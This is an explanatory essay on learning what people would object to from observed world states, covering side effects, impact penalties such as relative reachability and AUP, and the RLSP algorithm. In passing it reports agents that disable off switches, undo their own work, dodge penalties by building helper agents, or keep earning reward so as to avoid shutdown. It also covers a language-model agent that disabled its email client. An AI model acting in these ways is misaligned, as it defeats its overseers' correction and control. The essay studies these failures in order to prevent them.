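# Inferring what people would object to by observing the world they live in

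## The problem of unstated objections

People object to many states of the world that they never think to mention. Researchers working on learning preferences from passive observation study whether an AI system could infer those objections without asking anyone, by looking at the current state of a room, photographs of how people arrange their belongings, or video of what they do. This work is part of AI safety and takes most of its mathematics from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns to act in ways that earn as much numerical reward as possible.

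The usual example comes from *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), which puts a simulated robot in a room with a purple door and a fragile vase in the middle of the floor. A person, Alice, asks the robot to go to the purple door but forgets to tell it to leave the vase alone. The robot's reward has a term for being at the door but none for the vase. The shortest path to the door runs through the vase, so the robot takes that path and breaks the vase.

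Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) explain in *Learning preferences by looking at the world* that the robot's model of the room correctly predicts the breakage, but the robot has no reason to count breakage as bad. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar study damage with a different cause. The agent's model leaves out some aspect of the environment, so its actions have consequences that it did not foresee. Better prediction would help with that kind of damage but would not protect Alice's vase.

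### Side effects and the frame problem

A side effect is a change an agent causes that its task did not call for. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. The paper argues that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference about the rest, so the agent may cause major disruption elsewhere for even a tiny gain on its task. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short an electrical socket or damage the walls, and no designer is likely to list every such harm.

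A similar problem arose earlier in logic. John McCarthy, who posed the frame problem with Patrick Hayes in 1969, described it in *The Frame Problem Today* (1986) as that of "avoiding having to state what doesn't change when an action occurs". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, a program has two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving it changes its position. If a red object is painted blue and then moved to the garden, anyone would conclude that the object in the garden is blue. The program cannot, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. Adding a rule for every non-effect would take nearly M × N extra rules for M actions and N properties. After much work, logicians found a way to avoid this. They assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary,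 a default they call the common sense law of inertia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now counts the technical problem as more or less solved.

A reward function has to cover what should stay the same as well as what should change, and far more things should stay the same. Amodei and colleagues note in a footnote that this resembles the frame problem. Shah and colleagues borrow the name, using "frame properties" for the things a reward should protect but usually omits.

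The resemblance is limited, though. The law of inertia concerns what *will* stay the same, and it works because most things do, but Alice's robot needs to know what *should* stay the same. Impact penalties roughly follow an analogous default, under which every change counts as bad unless someone asked for it. But people welcome many changes they never asked for, and as Amodei and colleagues remark, a robot need not avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

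Shah and colleagues say that people leave many preferences unstated because the world already satisfies them. Nobody thinks about the vase, because it is intact. Its condition is also evidence that people care about it, since it is presumably intact in part because they have been taking care of it. Amodei and colleagues had come close to this point when they argued that side effects tend to be bad because they disturb a status quo that may reflect human preferences.

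The problem also arises outside toy environments. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents their own email accounts and had twenty researchers probe them over two weeks. One agent was told to keep information confidential but had no tool to delete emails, so it disabled its email client altogether, without properly verifying that the sensitive information was gone. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still lists as an open problem how to state what people intend without leaving out important constraints or causing unwanted side effects.

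### The vase room in symbols

Write $s$ for a state of the room: where the robot is, whether the vase is whole. At each step the robot takes an action $a$, such as a move north, and the dynamics $T(s' \mid s, a)$ give the probability of each possible next state $s'$. A sequence of states, with or without the actions that link them, is a trajectory. Researchers could give every state its own reward, but it is more convenient to measure a few features of the state, $f(s)$, and attach a weight to each:

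$$r(s) = \theta \cdot f(s) = \theta_1 f_1(s) + \theta_2 f_2(s) + \dots$$

In the vase room, Shah and colleagues use features for the number of broken vases, standing on carpet and being at each door. Alice's instruction amounts to a positive weight on the purple door and zero on every other feature.

Suppose, for illustration, that the run lasts ten steps and the purple door has a weight of 1. The straight path breaks the vase on step 2 and reaches the door on step 4, while the path around the vase reaches the door on step 6. The robot earns 1 for every step that it ends at the door, so if broken vases have a weight of zero, the straight path earns 7 and the detour 5. Now give broken vases a weight of $-w$. The vase stays broken for nine steps, so the straight path earns $7 - 9w$, and the detour earns more if $w$ exceeds 2/9. A fairly mild dislike of broken vases would therefore be enough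 to make the robot go around. Alice has such a dislike, but the robot's reward has a zero in its place, so learning her objection means learning that weight.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with observed behaviour and looks for the reward function that best explains it, the reverse of reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and produces behaviour. Economists have long done much the same thing under the name of dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that researchers in the two fields derived closely related formulas from separate starting points. The largest published application that they know of is in Google Maps, where researchers used 110 million trips to fit a 360-million-parameter model of how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety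 and scenery. The model improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

Any such inference needs a model of how a person's preferences produce her actions, and the model has to allow for mistakes. The usual choice is to treat the person as Boltzmann-rational:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the person can expect if she takes action $a$ in state $s$ and carries on from there, and $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ she acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows the chance of a mistake falls towards zero. For any $\beta$ above zero, she makes a mistake less often the more reward it would lose her. With $\beta = 1$ and two actions that differ in value by 3, she takes the better one about twenty times as often as the other. If they differ by 0.1, she takes them almost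 equally often.

The observer then works out how probable the recorded behaviour would be under each candidate set of weights $\theta$. A person would be unlikely to regularly walk two steps out of her way to get round a vase unless she minded vases being broken.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that the same formula covers much more than watched actions. A correction, an instruction or even reaching for the off switch can count as a choice from a set of options. Often nobody lists the options, so the observer has to guess them. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead the observer to infer the wrong reward. For example, walking round a vase reveals a preference only if walking through it was possible.

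The model has other weak points. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes clear that the formula describes imperfect optimisation and does not by itself model learning or exploring. It is a poor fit for a person who has just moved house and is trying out places for the sofa. The observer also has to choose or estimate a value for $\beta$, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating it is particularly harmful. An observer that assumes Alice is a near-perfect planner has to explain each of her slips as a preference, so if she knocks over a vase by accident, it concludes that she wanted the vase broken. Even with the right model, many different rewards usually fit the same behaviour.

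### How much each kind of evidence reveals

Observers rarely get a full record of what someone did. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) compare poorer records with richer ones. They define a data source $f$ as no more ambiguous than another source $g$ if any two reward functions that cannot be distinguished using $f$ also cannot be distinguished using $g$. They prove that this holds whenever $g$ can be computed from $f$. Discarding part of a record therefore never makes the reward clearer, and one can start with the richest record and see what information is lost by removing parts of it.

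A demonstration that records both states and actions gives the most information. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who guides a robot's arm through a task by hand while the robot records its joint angles (the states) and joint torques (the actions).

Without the actions, a demonstration is a sequence of states. How much information this loses depends on the dynamics. In a grid where every move leads to a different square, an observer who knows the rules can infer each action from the states before and after it. In other environments, different actions can lead to the same state. Trying a locked door and pausing in front of it may leave the world in the same state, though only trying the door shows that somebody wanted to get in. However, learning from states alone makes it possible to learn from a demonstrator with a different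 body. A slow robot cannot copy the actions of a fast one, as Burnwal and colleagues point out, but it may still be able to aim for the same states.

Video records only what a camera can see of the states. Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models*, observe that footage of people often shows the task, how objects move and when contact happens, but rarely the forces or anything like a reward. *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video* (2024) adds that touch and depth are missing too. It also describes a problem that matters more for inferring objections, which is that unlabelled video gives no way to tell which part of a change a given agent caused and which part came from the environment. A vase falling over on film could be evidence of someone's preferences if they pushed it, but not if the wind blew it over.

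Shuffling the frames of a video removes the order and pace of events. If a vase is on the shelf in one image and on the table in another, the images do not show which position came first. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for robots that must follow personal preferences, includes a preference that the robot speed up while putting groceries in a basket. The benchmark scores this preference on the robot's trajectory because a still image cannot show whether the robot sped up.

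In the most extreme case, the observer sees only a single state. It also lacks repetition, so it cannot tell a habit from something people did once. But it can still notice shoes lined up at an entrance, which someone must have arranged, or an untrodden carpet next to a paved path, which suggests that people have been keeping off it. Jeon and colleagues mention both examples. To draw such conclusions, the observer has to know how the world works. Otherwise, as Shah and colleagues say, it is hard to tell whether people created a feature of the state at all. Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), uses known dynamics to work through the pasts that could have led to the present state.

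This ordering cannot rank a single state against a video. In that work, a "single state" is a full description of the world, including things no camera would show, so one cannot compute it from photographs, or the photographs from it. A single state contains less information than a sequence of full states, and a single photograph contains less than either a single state or a video.

The order is roughly reversed for availability. Karcini and colleagues note that demonstrations on robots are expensive, while video of people is abundant. The state of any room people live in can be observed for free.

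### What counts as an objection

A state is objectionable if the people affected would say it should not have been brought about. This is a stronger condition than nobody having wished for it. A wish has a positive weight, indifference has a weight of zero and an objection has a negative weight. The problem with Alice's instruction is that it gives no way to tell objections from indifference.

Shah and Krasheninnikov argue that a spotless dining room shows its owners want the floor clean. If they wanted it dirty, it would be dirty by now. If they were indifferent, someone would have walked in with dirty shoes at some point, and it would be dirty anyway. A dusty vase is only weak evidence of what people think of dust, because dust settles without any effort, whatever they prefer. How much an observer can infer from the state of something therefore depends on whether people had to make an effort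 to keep it that way.

Most objections can also be outweighed. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) notes that it is acceptable to knock over a vase, but not an inhabited building, to save someone's life. A negative weight can express this trade-off because a large enough gain elsewhere outweighs the penalty, but a constraint cannot because it rules out a state whatever reward it would bring.

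People may also object to how a state came about. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) distinguishes objectives that evaluate outcomes from objectives that evaluate an agent's actions directly, and $r(s)$ evaluates outcomes. Suppose an heirloom is missing from a shelf. The owner may have given it to her daughter, or a cleaning robot may have thrown it out, but a reward that depends only on what is on the shelf must be the same in both cases. Rewards that depend on more than a single state avoid this problem. Skalse and colleagues attach rewards to transitions from one state to the next, and Jeon and colleagues attach them to whole trajectories. One could also keep $r(s)$ and add a feature for who removed the heirloom, but the observer would then need evidence of who removed it, which a photograph of the empty shelf doesn't provide.

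Researchers disagree about whether to fill in the missing weights, and how. One approach penalises change itself, without inferring what anyone wants. A second infers preferences from the current state of the environment, on the grounds that people have already arranged it to suit themselves. A third infers the rewards or prohibitions that would explain people's behaviour. A fourth relies on pretrained models, which may have learned enough from human text and images to recognise a smashed vase as unwelcome without further inference.

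The disagreement is about three questions. Can any amount of observation establish what people want? Does the observed world reflect only what people want, or also what they put up with and what they lacked the means to change? When a system recognises an objection, does it act on it?

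## Penalising change without inferring preferences

When people have arranged a room to suit themselves, side effects tend to be bad. A robot that changes very little will therefore avoid most of what they would object to, without anyone having to work out their objections. An impact penalty applies this idea by lowering the agent's reward in proportion to how much it changes the world. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe such a penalty as a coarse approximation of the part of the reward that covers everything outside the task.

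Another argument for penalising change doesn't depend on the room being well arranged. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) treat reward design as a game with many rounds, in which designers write a reward, watch what the agent does and then correct the reward. A correction comes too late if a factory robot has already wrecked an expensive machine. But wrecking the machine gets in the way of many possible goals, probably including the designers' real one. An agent that keeps its ability to pursue many different goals will therefore often keep its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody can yet say what that is.

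Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who developed several of these penalties, called this "minimalistic value alignment" on the podcast AXRP (2021). Human values are complicated, so a general rule about what people don't want may be easier to capture. An agent that doesn't infer preferences also can't infer the wrong ones. For example, it leaves a dusty vase alone whether or not the owner wants it cleaned.

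Most proposals have the same form:

$$r_{\text{task}}(s_t) - \lambda \, d(s_t, s'_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the actual state, $s'_t$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far apart they are, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that difference weighs against the task. The baseline, $d$ and $\lambda$ are all difficult to choose.

### What to compare the world with

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, built small simulated worlds to show how a poor baseline can give an agent a reason to behave badly. The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state, which works well as long as only the agent changes anything. In one of their worlds, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry diner, and the agent only has to reach a goal square. Once the diner has eaten the sushi, every state with sushi in it is out of reach, so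 the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The diner would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent no longer has a reason to step in. But the agent may now have a reason to undo its own work, which is known as offsetting. In another of the worlds, a vase on a belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent therefore takes the vase off, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt.

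Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent an agent from undoing its own work, such as by putting a vase back on a conveyor belt after taking it off. The agent compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it off, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase breaking after being dropped from a tall building, the agent also has to simulate what would happen if it did nothing from then on.

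Krakovna and colleagues adopted the stepwise baseline when they revised their paper in 2019, but a year later they recommended against it. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. From then on, doing nothing would leave the door open and the vase broken, so the agent has no reason to close the door, even though people would want it to offset the effect of opening it.

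| Baseline | Sushi on its way to a diner | Vase that the agent has rescued | Door that the agent has opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes it away | Keeps it safe | Closes it |
| Inaction | Leaves it alone | Puts it back to break | Closes it |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves it alone | Keeps it safe | Leaves it open |

Each baseline fails in one of the three cases. Lindner and colleagues explain the conflict between the last two columns by distinguishing means from ends. The agent opened the door only to get to the shop, so it should close it again, but saving the vase was the point of the task. Neither inaction baseline makes this distinction. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the ordinary inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for every step on which the vase stays intact. Lindner and colleagues reply that an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has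 a reason to avoid being shut down.

Doing nothing is not always safe. An agent driving along a winding road would crash if it did nothing. As Krakovna and colleagues noted in their 2019 revision, an agent that compares the effects of its actions with that outcome would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

### How to measure the difference

One could simply check whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. But then every irreversible change incurs the maximum penalty, and an agent that has broken one vase may as well break a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead, which is the average loss of reachability over all states:

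$$d(s_t, s'_t) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \max\{0,\ R(s'_t, g_i) - R(s_t, g_i)\}$$

Here $g_1, \dots, g_K$ are all the states the world could be in, and $R(x, y)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $y$. In a world without randomness, $R(x, y) = \gamma_r^N$, where $N$ is the smallest number of steps from $x$ to $y$. It is zero if the agent cannot reach $y$ from $x$. When $\gamma_r = 1$ (no discounting), only whether a state is reachable matters, not how long it takes to reach.

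Suppose a room has two places for the robot to stand, left and right, and a vase that is intact or broken, which makes four possible states. While the vase is intact, the robot can reach all four by moving and breaking the vase. Once the vase is broken, it can reach only the two states with a broken vase. Losing two of the four states gives an undiscounted penalty of 0.5. Walking from left to right has no undiscounted penalty because the robot can walk back. With $\gamma_r = 0.9$, and one step for either moving or breaking the vase, the penalty is about 0.05 for walking and 0.48 for breaking the vase. Discounting therefore slightly penalises even harmless movement. It also causes the offsetting problem in the belt world, which the undiscounted version avoids.

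The penalty stays at about 0.5 in a larger room, since roughly half of all states still have the vase intact. In the ten-step example from the previous section, the straight path earned 7 and the detour 5, and the vase stayed broken for nine steps. With the inaction baseline, the straight path earns $7 - 4.5\lambda$, so the robot takes the detour if $\lambda$ exceeds 4/9, even though it has no information about how Alice feels about vases.

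That is the attraction of the method, but it also means that the penalty has little to do with how much anyone minds the change. If the room contains several fragile objects, breaking each one halves the number of states the robot can still reach. The first breakage adds 0.5 to the penalty, whether the object is an heirloom or a jam jar. The second adds 0.25 and the third 0.125, so the total is higher for a hundred breakages than for one, but it soon levels off.

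Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner and colleagues proposed, measures changes in what the agent could achieve. The designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_N$. For each one, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could go on to collect if it took action $a$ in state $s$. The agent then maximises

$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

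where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing.

Surprisingly, the auxiliary rewards can be random. If each state in the four-state room gets a random reward, the best state has an intact vase half the time. In those cases, an agent that cares about the long run would lose a lot of reward by breaking the vase. With five independent reward functions, the chance that breaking the vase causes no such loss under any of them is only 1 in 32. Turner and colleagues found that five random functions were enough in one of their small worlds.

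AUP penalises both gains and losses in ability, while relative reachability penalises only losses. If doing nothing would lead to the agent being switched off, disabling the switch lets it keep options it would otherwise have lost, so a penalty on losses alone does not discourage this. *Low-impact agency*, a review by Naiff and Goel (2023), describes a loophole in penalising gains, which is that the agent could build a second agent whose growing abilities would not count as the first agent's.

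Both measures began as plausible formulas. The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues instead tries to derive a measure from the reason side effects matter, which is that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. A robot that breaks a vase cannot later put flowers in it for a dinner party. In this future-tasks approach, the agent earns an extra reward for being able to reach each possible goal state. If the goal is $n$ steps from the actual state and $n'$ steps from the baseline state, the reward for that goal is $\gamma^{\max(n, n')}$. This reward cannot exceed its baseline value, so the agent gains nothing by stopping a diner from eating sushi.

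In a deterministic world, this gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability. The paper also formally defines an incentive to interfere, which exists if some behaviour would earn the agent more than following the baseline when the task reward is zero. Krakovna and colleagues prove that their method creates no such incentive in deterministic worlds, but they leave the general case open. As Krakovna explained on AXRP, if there is a 10% chance that someone will come in and eat the sushi, the agent should leave it alone whether or not they come, and averaging over the two cases does not capture that.

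### What the experiments found

Krakovna and colleagues' 2019 revision tested agents in a world where the agent has to push a box out of its way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can't move it again, and a slightly longer one leaves it movable. The agent can't restore the exact starting state after either route. Agents with the all-or-nothing measure took the short route whatever the baseline, while agents with relative reachability or AUP's measure took the longer one.

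Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small worlds, and it passed all of them. Relative reachability in its original form failed two, because the agent disabled its off switch in one and put the rescued vase back on the belt in the other. An AUP agent also put the vase back when given the ordinary inaction baseline, and disabled the switch when only losses counted. AUP's advantage therefore seems to come from its baseline and its treatment of gains, and Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass with the same changes.

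The future-tasks agent avoided both side effects and interference in every world small enough for Krakovna and colleagues to calculate the extra reward exactly. In the largest world, they had to estimate it with a neural network, and the agent caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no penalty.

Relative reachability scales poorly because it needs a value for every pair of states, whereas AUP needs only one learned function for each auxiliary reward. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states, based on Conway's Game of Life. The agent earns reward for tasks such as creating grey cells in marked areas, and they measured how much it disturbed green patterns that its reward ignores. Their single auxiliary reward came from a neural network trained on random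 exploration.

On the one task with randomly appearing cells, AUP earned 111% of a standard agent's reward and caused 39% of its side effects. On another task it removed only about a quarter of the side effects. An agent given a cruder penalty for every difference from the starting state often protected the green patterns better than AUP did, but it earned less reward, and usually none on the task with random cells.

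These are good results for a method with no built-in information about green cells. But SafeLife treats every disturbance of a green pattern as bad, so it cannot test whether AUP would also prevent changes that people would welcome. The small worlds have a similar limit, because their designers decided in advance which changes were harmful.

### How much to penalise

In Turner and colleagues' small worlds, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 but ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue the auxiliary goals. The penalty for finishing is therefore $\lambda$, and an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never finishes. In SafeLife, the agent stopped moving altogether when $\lambda$ was too high.

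Designers can start with a high penalty weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of good weights can be very narrow, so one reduction may take the agent straight from doing nothing to doing something unsafe. In chaotic environments there may be no good weight. If every movement eventually changes the weather, every movement has a large impact, and an agent that predicts consequences more accurately will find it even harder to act.

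Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust $\lambda$ while the agent is running. They replace AUP's learned functions with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller AI models. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a designated safe action. After each step, the agent observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and updates

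$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the average loss that the designers are willing to accept and $\eta$ is a step size. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a loss of 1 raises $\lambda$ by 0.095, and a step without loss lowers it by 0.005. It takes 19 clean steps to cancel out one bad one, which keeps the long-run rate at about one in twenty.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss after step $t$ is at most

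$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}$$

where $\bar\lambda$ is a value high enough to make the agent always choose the safe action. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary picks. It can be weak early on, however. If $\bar\lambda$ is 2, $\lambda_0$ is 0 and $\eta$ is 0.1, the second term is 0.21 after 100 steps and falls to 0.0021 only after 10,000.

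In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a text adventure with ethical choices while five instances of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options for qualities such as honesty and harm. Without a penalty, the violation rate was 21.5%. With targets of 5%, 10% and 15%, it was 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7% respectively. The 15% target did not reduce the agent's reward, but the 5% target reduced it from 54 to 39.5. In a separate test on software repairs, the rate of unwanted outcomes also stayed close to the target.

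The guarantee requires a safe action in every situation and a record of the loss after every step, though Overman and Bayati also derive weaker bounds for noisy or late records. The guarantee covers an average, so it permits some violations, and they say it is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The approach also gives up much of the original idea, because something has to supply the loss. In the text adventure, further calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations, so the loss depended on a model's judgement of right and wrong. In Alice's room, somebody would have to tell the robot each time it had done something she minded.

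### Changes that people want

The main objection to impact penalties is that they also punish good changes. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant, with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. The system would choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces more oxygen. Changing the penalty's weight $\lambda$ does not help, because the plant either shuts down or risks releasing the toxic waste. If the system found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would discourage that too.

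Krakovna and colleagues reply that the reward for a task can outweigh the penalty for changes the task requires. The reward for making an omelette can be large enough to outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs, while the small gain from taking a shorter path does not outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase. This works when the reward covers the change in question, but it works less well for the benefits that follow from a task. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, gave the example of an AI system that finds a cure for cancer. The patients who survive go on to do many things they would not otherwise have done, and listing all of these in the reward would be very hard. Krakovna agreed that this was difficult and said she had no good answer.

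Rohin Shah, who led the work on the vase room, has argued that the problem is more general. People want an impact penalty to be independent of human values, prevent catastrophes and leave the agent useful, and Shah thinks it is very hard to achieve all three. A large penalty stops the agent from being useful, a small one allows catastrophes, and one in between may do some of both. Shah gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. If people had valued human superiority at games above almost everything else, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. The physical events would have been the same, so a penalty independent of human values would have to permit AlphaGo in both cases or forbid it in both.

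Naiff and Goel discuss a more extreme case, in which an AI system calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone would be trivial by comparison. They conclude that a measure of impact has to include some information about what matters to people.

On AXRP, Krakovna said she pretty much agreed with Shah, but she did not think impact penalties had to be independent of values. Designers could build some information about preferences into the way the agent represents the world, or give some states more weight than others. She was not sure this would be easier than learning human values in general, though she thought a separate penalty might at least make the reward easier to interpret. With suitable weights, the agent would be penalised far more for breaking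 an heirloom than a jam jar, but the designers would first need to find out which object people care about.

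## Inferring preferences from a single observed state

A robot could learn which objects people care about from how they have treated them. By the time somebody switches on a household robot, people have usually lived in the house for years and had many chances to change whatever bothered them. Shah and colleagues therefore claim that people have already optimised the state of such a place for what they want. If an heirloom has survived ten years on a low shelf in a busy hallway, people have probably taken care to protect it.

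This would also explain why an impact penalty works as well as it does. But a penalty on change doesn't account for why people arranged the room as they did. Shah and colleagues try to infer those reasons, so that a robot can avoid the changes people would mind and still make the ones they would welcome.

People reason this way too. An article on the AI research site AIhub gives the example of someone who comes across an elaborate house of cards. They have probably never been in that situation, and evolution can hardly have prepared them for it, yet they take care not to knock it down. They can infer that someone must have built it, and that nobody would put in so much effort without caring about the result.

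Shah and Krasheninnikov describe a brute-force way for a robot to infer Alice's preferences from the current state of a room. The robot would simulate what Alice would have done under every possible reward function and keep the ones that could have led to that state. Most of the remaining reward functions would penalise broken vases, just as a spotless dining room suggests its owners want the floor clean. No computer could check every reward function, so RLSP looks for the best one by gradually adjusting its weights.

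### Adding up the possible pasts

Suppose Alice switches the robot on at time 0, when the room is in state $s_0$. She has been acting for $H$ steps before that, starting from a state $s_{-H}$. The number $H$ is her planning horizon. RLSP treats her as Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$, which loses nothing because larger weights have the same effect as a larger $\beta$. If her weights are $\theta$, the probability of a particular trajectory $\tau$ is

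$$p(\tau \mid \theta) = p(s_{-H}) \prod_{t=-H}^{-1} \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)\; T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

In words, this is the probability of the starting state, multiplied at every step by the probability that Alice takes the action and the probability that the action leads to the next state. Her choice probabilities $\pi_t$ are proportional to $\exp Q_t(s,a)$, and RLSP works out the values backwards from time 0:

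$$Q_t(s,a) = \theta \cdot f(s) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s'), \qquad V_t(s) = \ln \sum_a \exp Q_t(s,a)$$

$V_t$ is a soft version of taking the best action. If two actions are worth 0 and 3, for example, $V_t$ is about 3.05.

This model of behaviour comes from maximum causal entropy IRL, which was the most popular form of IRL according to Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that it becomes much simpler in a world without randomness. If Alice's starting state is also fixed, the probability of each possible trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward:

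$$p(\tau \mid \theta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_t \theta \cdot f(s_t)\Big)$$

Gleave and Toyer warn against using the simple formula when outcomes are random. In their example, a person can take a safe path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise loses 100. The simple formula treats the lucky outcome as something the person can choose for a small penalty, so it may predict that she will take the shortcut. RLSP uses the full version, which doesn't have this problem.

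In ordinary IRL, the observer has watched Alice and knows $\tau$. A robot that has just arrived knows only the last state, so RLSP adds up the probabilities of all the trajectories that end there:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

With five actions and 20 steps, Alice could have chosen any of about 95 trillion sequences of actions. RLSP doesn't have to list them, because many pasts pass through the same states. It keeps track only of $P_t(s)$, the probability that Alice is in state $s$ at step $t$, and computes each step from the one before:

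$$P_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s} P_t(s) \sum_{a} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \pi_t(a \mid s, \theta)$$

In a deterministic room with 1,000 possible states, this takes about 100,000 additions. It still requires a complete list of states and full knowledge of the dynamics, so Shah and colleagues tested RLSP only in very small worlds.

### What an intact vase is evidence of

A smaller example shows where the evidence comes from. Suppose a vase stands on the short route between two doors, and Alice has made three trips between them, choosing her route independently each time. She can go through the vase or take a detour that lowers her reward by 1. If she cares about the vase, going through it lowers her reward by 2. A robot that finds the vase intact can conclude that she took the detour every time.

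If Alice cares, the detour is worth $-1$ and the short route $-2$, so the probability that she takes the detour is

$$\frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1} + e^{-2}} \approx 0.731$$

and the probability that she takes it on all three trips is $0.731^3$, or about 0.39. If she is indifferent, the short route costs her nothing. The probability of one detour is then 0.269, and the probability of three is about 0.019. An intact vase is therefore about 20 times as likely if she cares. A robot that began with no opinion either way would now be 95% sure that she does.

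The result depends heavily on the layout of the room:

| Layout | Vase intact if Alice cares | Vase intact if she is indifferent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the vase costs 1 | 0.39 | 0.019 | 20 |
| Both routes are equally long | 0.68 | 0.125 | 5.5 |
| Going through the vase costs 5 in extra walking | 0.997 | 0.980 | 1.02 |
| No route goes through the vase | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The vase looks the same in every row, but the rows differ in whether Alice could have broken it and how much effort it took to avoid it. If no route goes through the vase, its condition is no evidence of what she thinks of vases. If both routes are equally long, avoiding the vase three times is some evidence that she wants it intact, because an indifferent person would probably have gone through it at least once. The evidence is stronger if she had to take a longer route to avoid it.

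When the detour lowers the reward by 1, each extra trip also multiplies the ratio by about 2.7, so ten trips would give a ratio of about 22,000. A single state can contain this much information because the vase the robot sees has survived every trip.

### Fitting the weights

RLSP looks for the weights that make the observed state most likely. It starts with a guess and repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that increases $\ln p(s_0 \mid \theta)$ fastest, which is the direction of the gradient:

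$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau \mid s_0, \theta)\; \nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

This formula comes from differentiating the sum over pasts, rewriting each $\nabla p(\tau)$ as $p(\tau) \nabla \ln p(\tau)$, and dividing by $p(s_0)$. The ratio $p(\tau)/p(s_0)$ is the probability that $\tau$ happened, given how the room ended up. The other factor, $\nabla \ln p(\tau)$, is the gradient that ordinary IRL would use if the robot had watched Alice follow $\tau$. RLSP therefore averages the IRL gradients for every past that could have led to the present, giving more weight to more probable pasts.

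In a deterministic world, the IRL gradient for one past is

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta) = \sum_t f(s_t) - \mathcal{F}(s_{-H})$$

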